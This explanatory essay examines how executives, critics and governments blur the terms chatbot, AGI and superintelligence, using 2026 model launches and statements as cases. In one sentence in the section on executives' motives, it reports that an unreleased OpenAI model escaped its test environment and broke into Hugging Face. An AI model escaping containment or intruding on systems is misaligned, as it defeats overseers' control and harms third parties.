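# How public debate confuses chatbots, AGI and superintelligence

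## What do "chatbot", "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean, and what counts as confusing them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad term for computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, writing a program or winning at chess. Three narrower terms are central to most public argument about AI. A chatbot, or assistant, is a product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that people use by typing or talking to it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches humans at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every field.

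People use chatbots every day, but nobody has built a superintelligence. Whether anyone has built AGI depends on the definition, and some company leaders have begun to suggest that they have. A sentence can therefore be true of ChatGPT and false of a superintelligence, or the reverse, and readers often cannot tell which one the speaker meant. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) complain in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* that the scholarly literature, too, often uses AGI, superintelligence and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably.

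### Product, model and agent

People use "ChatGPT" to mean both the product and the model. The model is the trained system, in effect an enormous set of numbers that turns an input into an output. The product is what the company builds around the model, including the chat window, web search, the record of earlier conversations and the limits on what it will answer. A company can use one model in several products, or replace a product's model and keep the name. An agent is a model with tools and a goal. Someone asks for an outcome, and the agent takes many steps, such as opening files, clicking, and writing and running code, before it reports back.

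A model's test score can depend heavily on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the nonprofit's tests of the model that OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. Testers connect a model to the games through software called a harness. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In a second harness, it also kept its internal reasoning from one move to the next. At the same effort setting, it scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the second. (News reports usually quote 62.7% for the standard harness, which is Astra's score at maximum effort.) Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills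 improve* points out that the model itself was the same in both runs. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* relays the complaint that rival developers cannot use the second harness. That is a fair objection to using the scores to rank models, but a weaker one if the aim is to learn what Astra can do with the equipment its maker designed for it.

A picture of chatbots from 2023 is out of date, because the leading assistants now also work as agents. OpenAI says Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, research a topic and draft the summary, build and test a website, and install and troubleshoot software. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task, and 41.4% on a test of multi-step office workflows. Business Standard reports that in security testing it found and used two previously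 unknown flaws in the engine of Google's browser, and OpenAI has restricted Astra's most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users.

### Three ways to define AGI

Rival definitions of AGI measure different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts them by the achievement each requires. Three common kinds are definitions by paid work, by learning ability, and by the range of the human mind.

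The best-known definition of AGI based on paid work is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To qualify, a system must do this work without someone directing each step, but it can be trained in any way and need not think like a human. Aguilera Briones objects that the wording doesn't specify which occupations count, what quality is required, how much supervision is allowed, or at what cost. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer principles put less emphasis on AGI.

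François Chollet, a French computer scientist, proposed a different definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer who knows the task in advance can produce any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined it instead as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after accounting for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how much the test differs from that practice.

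Chollet defines the last of these precisely. He compares the shortest program that performs perfectly in practice with the shortest program that performs well enough in the test. The difficulty is the share of the test program that someone would still have to write if they already had the practice program. It is close to one if the practice program hardly helps, and zero if that program works unchanged, in which case the test doesn't measure intelligence. ARC Prize builds its games on this idea and defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

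*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI by comparison with people, as a system whose abilities "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the score, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed. These come from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests. A score of 100% is AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The paper leaves out physical skill and professional know-how. It explicitly measures human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI.

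Put GPT-6 Astra up against each of these and the verdict changes.

The published evidence suggests that AI can't yet do most paid work as well as people. OpenAI gave no Astra result for GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable tasks, according to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes on the model's scores. The research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own staff's regular jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors of both, and none met the standard for employees. One research group's tasks cover only a small part of "most economically valuable work",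 so these results are some way from proof. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, though its results are for slightly older models. It uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counts how often human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the best result as of July 2026 as 16.1%, up from 2.5% eight months before.

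Astra does well on a test of learning, but the result doesn't settle whether it meets Chollet's definition. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to solve a game on first meeting it. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. Astra needed fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels when it used the harness that preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but declines to call Astra AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound in a way that the world is not. It also expects a future AGI to manage with the standard harness. The measure also differs from Chollet's definition, because counting moves inside a game leaves out everything the model absorbed in training. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher interviewed by Musser in *AI labs are claiming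 “AGI” is imminent*, holds that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet first, and Astra is far from meeting that standard.

The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published for the range of human mental abilities are for models older than Astra. GPT-5's lowest score was zero, for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Astra cannot reach 100% without this ability, and quickly working out an unfamiliar game is poor evidence that a system will remember next month what it learned today.

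Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on a bolder claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held up only under a definition based solely on task performance. It failed under definitions based on learning and on human cognition, and it could not be settled under the economic definition without data on machines replacing workers. Aguilera Briones acknowledges the limit that one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring. Still, the main result is hard to dispute. Most of the disagreement existed before anyone examined a system, because people define AGI differently.

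### Superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes humans in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

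The philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced Good's term with "superintelligence" in his 2014 book of that name. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, quote his definition: an intellect counts as a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom adds that he is leaving two matters open, how anyone would build such a thing and whether it would have conscious experience. The second deserves notice, because many people assume that a superintelligence would have to be a conscious being. Self-improvement is not part of his definition either. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane keep "ultraintelligence" as a separate word for a system that can also redesign itself, though few others do. (The US government's "Super Intelligence", in two words and with capitals, is something else again: since September 2026 it has been the official name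 for everything the law calls artificial intelligence.)

By most definitions, superintelligence is far more capable than AGI. A machine with the all-round ability of one well-educated adult would fully meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI but fall far short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

### Generality, level and autonomy

Chatbots, AGI and superintelligence don't fit on a single scale, because they differ in more than one way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, and so confuse how many things a system can do with how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, the text-predicting systems from which today's chatbots descend, were barely articulate but general, because a user could ask them for almost anything. Agüera y Arcas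 concludes that AGI arrived with them, and said so in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. He is using "general" in its plain sense, while few of the people now announcing or awaiting AGI mean anything so modest.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", as Aguilera Briones summarises it, also grades depth of performance separately from breadth. It placed the leading language models of its time at a first level, "Emerging AGI", and kept the usual meaning of "AGI" for a higher level. Bostrom likewise allows for superintelligence confined to a single domain, and Erler and Müller give two examples: Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi.

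Generality is also a matter of degree. Chollet points out that humans are not fully general. We navigate very well in two dimensions, tolerably in three, and not at all in four. Most of us cannot multiply ten-digit numbers in our heads. In practice, "general" means general across the tasks that people care about.

A third dimension is autonomy, meaning how much a system does between human instructions. OpenAI's Charter makes it a condition of AGI. Many other definitions do not mention it, which Aguilera Briones considers a defect because it leaves unclear whether answering prompts well is enough to qualify as AGI. Autonomy depends on the set-up as well as the model. The same model has little autonomy in a chat window and much more when someone gives it a computer and a goal.

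Here are five systems on all three dimensions. The placements are rough.

| System | Generality | Level | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic only | Far above human | None: one answer per calculation |
| AlphaZero | Three board games | Above the best humans | Plays a whole game alone; people choose the game |
| First large language models | Almost anything in text | Weak | None: one reply per prompt |
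| GPT-6 Astra as an agent | Most work on a computer | Uneven: above experts in places, below a competent employee in others | Computer tasks of 40 minutes or so from one instruction |
| Superintelligence (hypothetical) | Virtually every field | Far above the best humans | Bostrom's definition leaves it open |

The last cell is easy to overlook. A machine that answered every question better than any human, but did nothing until asked, would fit Bostrom's wording. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would resist correction or pursue its own plans is adding autonomy to the definition. That may well be reasonable, given how hard companies are working on agents, but it needs a separate argument.

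"Uneven" in Astra's row describes a general feature of current AI, often called "jaggedness". These systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that look easier. In July 2026 the newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, was struck that a model able to work on research problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where people reliably score over 90%. Averages hide this unevenness. GPT-5's 57% from Hendrycks and colleagues combines full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing with that zero for memory storage. If they had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, the total would have been zero. People expect abilities to come together because in humans they roughly do, so they take a brilliant proof as a sign of general competence, or a silly mistake as a sign of general stupidity, but neither inference is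 safe with these systems. The weak spots also change. The model before GPT-5.6 had scored 0.43% on the same games, and Astra all but completed them two months after Alberto wrote.

### What counts as conflation

The referent of a statement about AI is the system, real or imagined, that the statement is about. Conflation is treating a statement about one kind of system as if it were about another. It takes three forms.

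**People use "AGI" to mean different systems.** The Italian newspaper il Giornale compared what eight well-known figures mean by AGI and found eight different ideas. It also noted that Elon Musk's usage shifts from AGI to superintelligence. Someone who reads interviews with Agüera y Arcas and Musk may think they disagree about when AGI arrives, when Agüera y Arcas means the language models of 2023 and Musk means a machine cleverer than any human.

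An advertisement confuses these terms when it **describes a company's goal as a present product**, for example by calling a chatbot subscription "superintelligence for your sales team". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promoters gain from this kind of vagueness, because a promise about an undefined future is almost impossible to check and can go on attracting money for years. The paper relies on statements by AGI's promoters and predates the models of 2026, which make its doubts about feasibility look weaker. Its point about checking still holds, since better models do not make a vague promise testable.

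**One confusion is attributing a property of one system to another.** Someone who argues that a superintelligence would be too muddled to threaten anybody, because chatbots make up references, is attributing a fault of current products to a system that by definition would not have it. People can just as easily make the reverse mistake and fear that the assistant on their phone is plotting because they have read that a superintelligence might.

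Many disputes about AGI involve no conflation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggests that people may one day date AGI to about the time of Astra, while ARC Prize declines to call Astra AGI. Both are talking about the same model and have seen the same scores, but they disagree about the threshold for AGI. Aguilera Briones describes a 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of general intelligence in a new model, in which the two sides largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted. More test results may never settle such disputes, because "intelligence", like "art" and "democracy", expresses a value judgement as well as a description. People who hold that chatbots, AGI and superintelligence lie on one path aren't conflating them either, as long as they argue for that view rather than assume it.

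A rough way to tell whether two sides really disagree or are talking about different things is to replace the disputed word with the name of the system and its set-up, then see whether they still disagree.

Some arguments need a closer look because they shift the standard while discussing the same system. One is the claim that Aguilera Briones tested: "Current systems outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, so they are AGI." It refers to real systems, and its premise may well be true. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare systems with a well-educated adult, but they require all ten abilities, while the claim requires only "many" tasks, which the speaker gets to choose. A listener who knows the stricter definition will come away believing that the systems have met it.

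## What do company leaders say, and which system do they mean?

### Brockman and the "AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) also quotes him on whether Astra marks the arrival of AGI: "I think it might be about this model." According to NDTV (2026), he went further, saying that for him personally, "I do think we're there." But he also told reporters that he left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualifies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

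These claims differ greatly in strength. "We're there" means that AGI exists now. "It might be about this model" is a guess about how people will date AGI in hindsight. An "era" isn't a system, so nobody can test one. Brockman uses the mildest wording in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), where he finds it "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era has begun, a claim that would be hard to disprove.

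He didn't settle on one model either. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He repeated this a few days after the launch in a social media post quoted by Business Today (2026). The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done far worse than Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and the next one was not yet public. Testing Astra couldn't refute his claim, because the claim also covered the previous and next models.

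Elsewhere in the same interview, Brockman used "AGI" to mean the product he hopes ChatGPT will become, which is closer to a product plan than to a scientific threshold. He was explaining why OpenAI no longer wants separate lines for consumers and businesses, and said the company wants to build "one AGI, one system, one unified stack" for people to use at home and at work.

OpenAI was more careful in writing. Its launch post calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but the body of the post uses the letters "AGI" only in the name of the ARC-AGI benchmarks. The company's official account on X also avoided the term, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). When Stratechery's interviewer said the post was matter-of-fact compared with those of OpenAI's competitors, Brockman replied that the company thinks hard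 about whether to talk about AI as a person or a tool, because it wants people to keep judgement and control. A tool can be general, so calling Astra a tool doesn't contradict calling it AGI. Still, people who read only the launch post would have had a very different idea of what OpenAI had released from those who read only the headlines.

It is also unclear which definition Brockman meant, since OpenAI has published two. Besides the Charter's definition, it has described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Constantin gives only the second when reporting Brockman's claim. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, speaking to Information Age, asked which humans such systems would be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. Under the Charter's definition, evidence about paid work would at least be relevant.

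Some of the replies also rejected a stronger claim than the one made. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but Brockman had not claimed that Astra matches every human ability. A system could fail some of an eight-year-old's tasks and still outperform adults at most paid work. Brockman hadn't said how strong his claim was, which made it easy for Walsh to answer a stronger one.

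### Altman's changing answers

Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, Information Age reports. He also suggested that it was "sort of" here, or at least close. He said that declaring AGI would have no significance because people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence".

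Altman has given many other answers. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was saying that the term was not useful, a change that Goldman (2025) describes in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. Asked in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* why OpenAI had made a burst of deals, he said that the company was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", as if the choice of word hardly mattered. Around the end of 2025 he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. Early in 2026 he thought AGI was "pretty close" and superintelligence "not that far off", The Decoder reported. In July he said "We are now in the singularity" in a clip that ABC News published as *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (2026).

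Better models would explain a move from "close" to "here", but not why AGI was perhaps already in the past in one interview and still approaching in a later one. Altman's use of "singularity" is even harder to explain. The word usually refers to the point at which I. J. Good's intelligence explosion changes the world faster than people can follow. Most people who use it would expect AGI to come first, yet about five weeks after announcing the singularity, Altman said only that AGI was "sort of" here.

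His "continuous ramp" also changes what "superintelligence" means. ChatGPT isn't a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, but if every model is partway up a ramp, the word can cover the whole ramp, including products that people already pay for.

### Huang's declarations and Marcus's ten tasks

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that companies use to train AI. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* He was defining AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. He pointed to the popularity of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and thought an AI could run such a company, though not Nvidia (TechSpot, 2026).

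On August 26, Huang was less enthusiastic. An analyst on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) asked what would happen to demand for chips if OpenAI reached AGI by the end of the year, as OpenAI had suggested it might. Huang said he expected demand to rise. He added that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", but called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". Eleven days later, he posted on X that "AGI has arrived".

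By AGI, Huang meant agents that could found a business when he spoke in March, agents that do many tasks in August, and Astra in September. The August claim is hard to make sense of, because a system that has reached AGI only for certain tasks is just good at those tasks. He gave no definition in September, and by his own March test that claim lacks evidence. A billion-dollar company built by one person with a model, or by an agent alone, is still "a hypothetical", according to the technology analyst Gil Luria, quoted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

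The Next Web reports that Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. In his post, Huang promised 400,000 more chips. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. On the day Huang posted, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

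Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Business Today quotes him calling the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He also produced his own test of ten tasks and thought Astra managed one or two of them.

The ten tasks come from *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a December 2024 bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had recently left his job advising OpenAI on readiness for AGI. If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage will give $20,000. The two sort the tasks by the kind of person who could do them.

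| Who could do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the plot; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; pick up almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language request |
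| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check |

A system that did every task in the first two rows would have only six and would lose. It would also need at least two from the last row, which hardly any well-educated adult could manage. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. It also points out that Marcus turned to this tougher list after helping to develop the definition of AGI published by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult. Roytburg conflates that definition with Marcus's list, presenting an Oscar-calibre screenplay as something a well-educated adult can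 write.

Marcus and Brundage never said that AGI requires all this. They rightly agreed that eight out of ten would be "strong evidence" of generality. Failing would be much weaker evidence against it, because a machine could match an educated adult in every area and still write mediocre screenplays. If Astra fell short on the first row, that would be far stronger evidence than any failure on the third.

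The score is rough. In his first notes on Astra, which a user copied into the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The bet is also more generous than a quick look at a new model, since it allows about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort on each task and gives a panel of judges months to decide. Marcus's complaint that Huang defined nothing is a better argument, because it doesn't depend on the list.

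### "Superintelligence" as a goal and as a brand

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has used the word "superintelligence" more than most company leaders. On an earnings call in July 2025 he defined it as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", which is at least as strong as Bostrom's definition, and said that developing it was "now in sight". He then listed advertising, social media feeds, business messaging, the Meta AI assistant and smart glasses. PYMNTS's *Meta Pours Billions Into AI While Reality Labs Bleeds Cash* describes these as areas where AI was already at work and superintelligence could speed things up. The progress he reported was on the order of 5% more purchases and sign-ups from Instagram advertisements. He was talking about both a hypothetical system that surpasses people at everything and an existing one that chooses which advertisement to show.

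A machine that surpassed all human abilities would be an event in world history, but Zuckerberg's phrase "personal superintelligence" makes it sound like something on a phone. By October 2026 he had linked the phrase to a product. "Muse is how we bring personal superintelligence to everyone," he said, in remarks that Asianet Newsable collected. Muse is the name of both Meta's family of models and the assistant built on them, which shops online for people, among other things. His sentence could mean that Muse will eventually lead to superintelligence, or that people can already use superintelligence today. If he meant the second, then by his own definition Muse would have to surpass humans in every way, and nobody has shown that it does. Meta was selling stock at the time, as part of planned offerings of about $97.5 billion.

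Microsoft uses "superintelligence" for something narrower. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who joined the company to run its AI division, set out a goal of "humanist superintelligence". He meant very advanced systems that stay within limits, serve people and mostly focus on particular fields, with medicine as a leading example. This usage has a precedent, since Bostrom also allowed for superintelligence in a single domain. It differs from Zuckerberg's in breadth, which matters most for risk, because a system that diagnoses diseases better than any doctor and does little else could not take over a company, let alone a country. An executive who promises superintelligence may therefore mean a better specialist or a machine that is better than everyone at everything.

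Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he dislikes the term "AGI" because it is imprecise and has picked up science-fiction baggage and hype. He prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at well above human speed.

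Amodei's description identifies a system much more clearly than any of the others. That system is also far more capable than most definitions of AGI require, since matching a well-educated adult doesn't mean outthinking Nobel laureates in many fields. He uses the modest term "powerful AI" for something near superintelligence, while Altman and Zuckerberg use "superintelligence" for a range of development that starts with today's products. Someone who hasn't read Amodei's essay could easily think "powerful AI" means the current Claude.

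### Why executives talk this way

Critics usually cite money first as the motive for such claims, and the timing often fits. OpenAI, valued at more than $852 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI is a marketing term, but told Information Age that it is "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. Huang was praising a product trained on his company's chips. Ambitious goals also attract staff, and in 2025 Meta was hiring star researchers for a unit it named Meta Superintelligence Labs.

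If investors were the main audience, though, leaders would probably make their boldest claims when investors are listening. Zuckerberg fits that pattern, but Huang doesn't. On the earnings call, an analyst came close to offering him AGI as a reason to buy Nvidia's shares, but he dismissed it and talked about profits. Nvidia's shares also fell 2% on the next trading day after the post on X, Roytburg reports, while the data-centre company CoreWeave, which is closely tied to OpenAI, rose 15%. Luria attributed the gains to Astra having restored OpenAI's technical lead.

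Roytburg also interviewed Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, who thinks share prices are the wrong way to judge whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. He argues that if they did, real interest rates would rise by about one percentage point for each point of extra growth, and Astra hardly moved them. That suggests investors discounted the AGI claim, but it can't show why anyone made it, since a claim that investors discount could still have been meant as a sales pitch.

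Executives may also believe what they say. Brockman ran a reading group on the long-term future of AI while he was at the payments company Stripe, and left in 2015 to work on AI, years before there was anything to sell. Earlier in 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text models are "going to go to AGI", and OpenAI acted on that belief by closing its video generator, Sora, to concentrate on them. In July an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, Altman says the company then slowed parts of its frontier research and delayed a major training run. These decisions cost money, so they are better evidence of belief than interviews are, though some critics regard the warnings as marketing too. They show that OpenAI's leaders take their technology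 seriously, but not which of the several meanings of "AGI" those leaders have in mind.

Some of the confusion must come from the vagueness of the terms themselves. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that it "hasn't played out like that at all". Marcus, who doesn't sell chips or chatbots, has also measured AI against two quite different standards, which suggests that commercial interest isn't the only cause. But speakers can easily fix the vagueness by saying what they mean, as Amodei did in a page. Huang explained his meaning to Fridman in one sentence, but left that explanation out in September, when including it would have been awkward.

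That leaves the advantage of making a claim that people can take two ways. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named a version of this manoeuvre after the motte-and-bailey castle, whose owner farms the open courtyard in good times and retreats to the tower under attack. Here the bold claim is "AGI has arrived", and the one that is easier to defend is "it's not unreasonable to feel that way". Brockman got headlines announcing that AGI had arrived, and could answer any critic by saying that he had left the decision to the reader. When Huang then dropped every qualification, Brockman shared the post but kept his hedge, adding in brackets that it might be this model, the last or the next.

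The pattern is real, but it doesn't prove that anyone planned it, since people who are honestly unsure also hedge. More than one of these explanations may be true. Most likely, Brockman sincerely believes something large has happened, has no agreed word for it, and has little reason to choose a more exact one. Financial interest does more to explain who made the boldest claim. As The Next Web observes, Brockman, who had a company to protect, hedged, while Huang had a market to address and did not.

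Better evidence could show whether the confusion comes from vague terms or from executives who benefit from being read two ways. Companies are legally liable for misleading statements in a share prospectus, so it will be informative to see whether OpenAI's prospectus describes its models as AGI or the company uses the word only in interviews. Interviewers could read out one definition and ask whether Astra meets it. If vague terms are the problem, executives should be happy to answer and their answers should start to agree, but if they benefit from the ambiguity, they will talk about eras and ramps instead. Private messages released in lawsuits would show whether leaders use the same words among themselves. Another useful sign would be whether they ever correct a headline that overstates their claim, as they surely would one that understated it. Anyone who believes a specific claim can also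 bet on it, as Brundage did, with named tasks, judges and a deadline.

### The executives' defence

Altman, Brockman and Huang have defended themselves with much the same argument, that the AGI threshold no longer matters. They argue that progress has been gradual, so any date for AGI is partly arbitrary, just as no single day turns a child into an adult. On this view, "this model, the last one, or the next one" is an honest answer. Some critics say a real AGI would have to store new memories in the model itself, whereas current agents write notes and read them back. Brockman considers such questions details and thinks what matters is whether the system learns from people and adapts to their needs. Huang told Nvidia's investors that AI now does useful work at a profit, and that this is what matters.

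Much of Altman's argument is persuasive. Experts differ so widely on what AGI means that declaring it would tell people little about what a model can do. But his own company's president, Brockman, declared it anyway. If AGI is an irrelevant marketing term, "Welcome to the AGI era" was marketing. Brockman needed to say what had changed if he meant to inform people, and he could have repeated what he told reporters, that the big step was a model that can operate a computer much as a person does. People can check that claim because it describes a specific ability of a specific system.

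Using the word "superintelligence" doesn't solve Altman's problem, because its boundary is as unclear as that of "AGI". The lack of clarity also matters much more, since "superintelligence" already has an established meaning in arguments about whether humans could lose control of machines. It makes sense to stop announcing milestones because progress is gradual, but that doesn't justify naming the whole process after its most advanced stage.

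## What happens when governments, laws and contracts use these words?

### How AI became "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 the US government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for what it had called artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump had tested the name in social media polls. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) describes the polls as backing the change, though a politician's polls mostly reach his own followers. When he announced the name to the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, Trump said the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". He also refused to slow AI down. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him as saying "We will only encourage superintelligence" and "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

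Capital letters and spaces are inaudible, so anyone in the hall who knew "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense heard Trump promise to promote machines that greatly exceed people in virtually every field. He was almost certainly talking about AI in general. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, thought it apparent that he didn't know the word already had a meaning. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, because his explanation was mostly about how "artificial" sounds.

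Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who was sponsoring a bill to ban superintelligence, answered Trump the next day. Experts warn that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people", Casar said, "But Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it." Casar took Trump's word in Bostrom's sense, which Trump probably hadn't meant. He still had a point, since a president who won't restrain AI in general won't restrain the most dangerous kind either, but accusing Trump of wanting superintelligence is more serious than accusing him of refusing to restrain it.

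Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on September 29, hours after a lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders. The administration's reasons for the new name don't all concern the same systems. Trump gave the simplest reason when he told reporters that artificial intelligence is "like fake news" (Business Today, *'AI is like fake news'*). This confuses two meanings of "artificial", "fake" and "made by people". The field's name uses the second meaning, as does "artificial light", which is real light.

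The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives a more serious reason. It says that today's most advanced ("frontier") systems far exceed what anyone imagined when the field was named seventy years ago. It also says that they do more than imitate parts of human intelligence and increasingly "amplify human ingenuity".

Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve AI's public image at a time of anger over electricity prices and jobs, a motive the order doesn't mention. Bloomberg's account is similar. If that was the aim, the word was an odd choice, because people who follow the debate about AI risk know "superintelligence" as the name for a machine that might end humanity.

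### What the order covers

Under the order, federal departments and agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Earlier regulations, contracts and grants can stay as they are. A president can't rewrite a statute, so the term "artificial intelligence" remains in the laws that agencies carry out.

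The order then defines the new name, "Super Intelligence", as whatever federal law calls artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code. Congress wrote that definition for a January 2021 law that coordinates federal AI research. The definition covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by people. The system must also take in information about its surroundings, automatically turn it into a model, and use the model to work out options.

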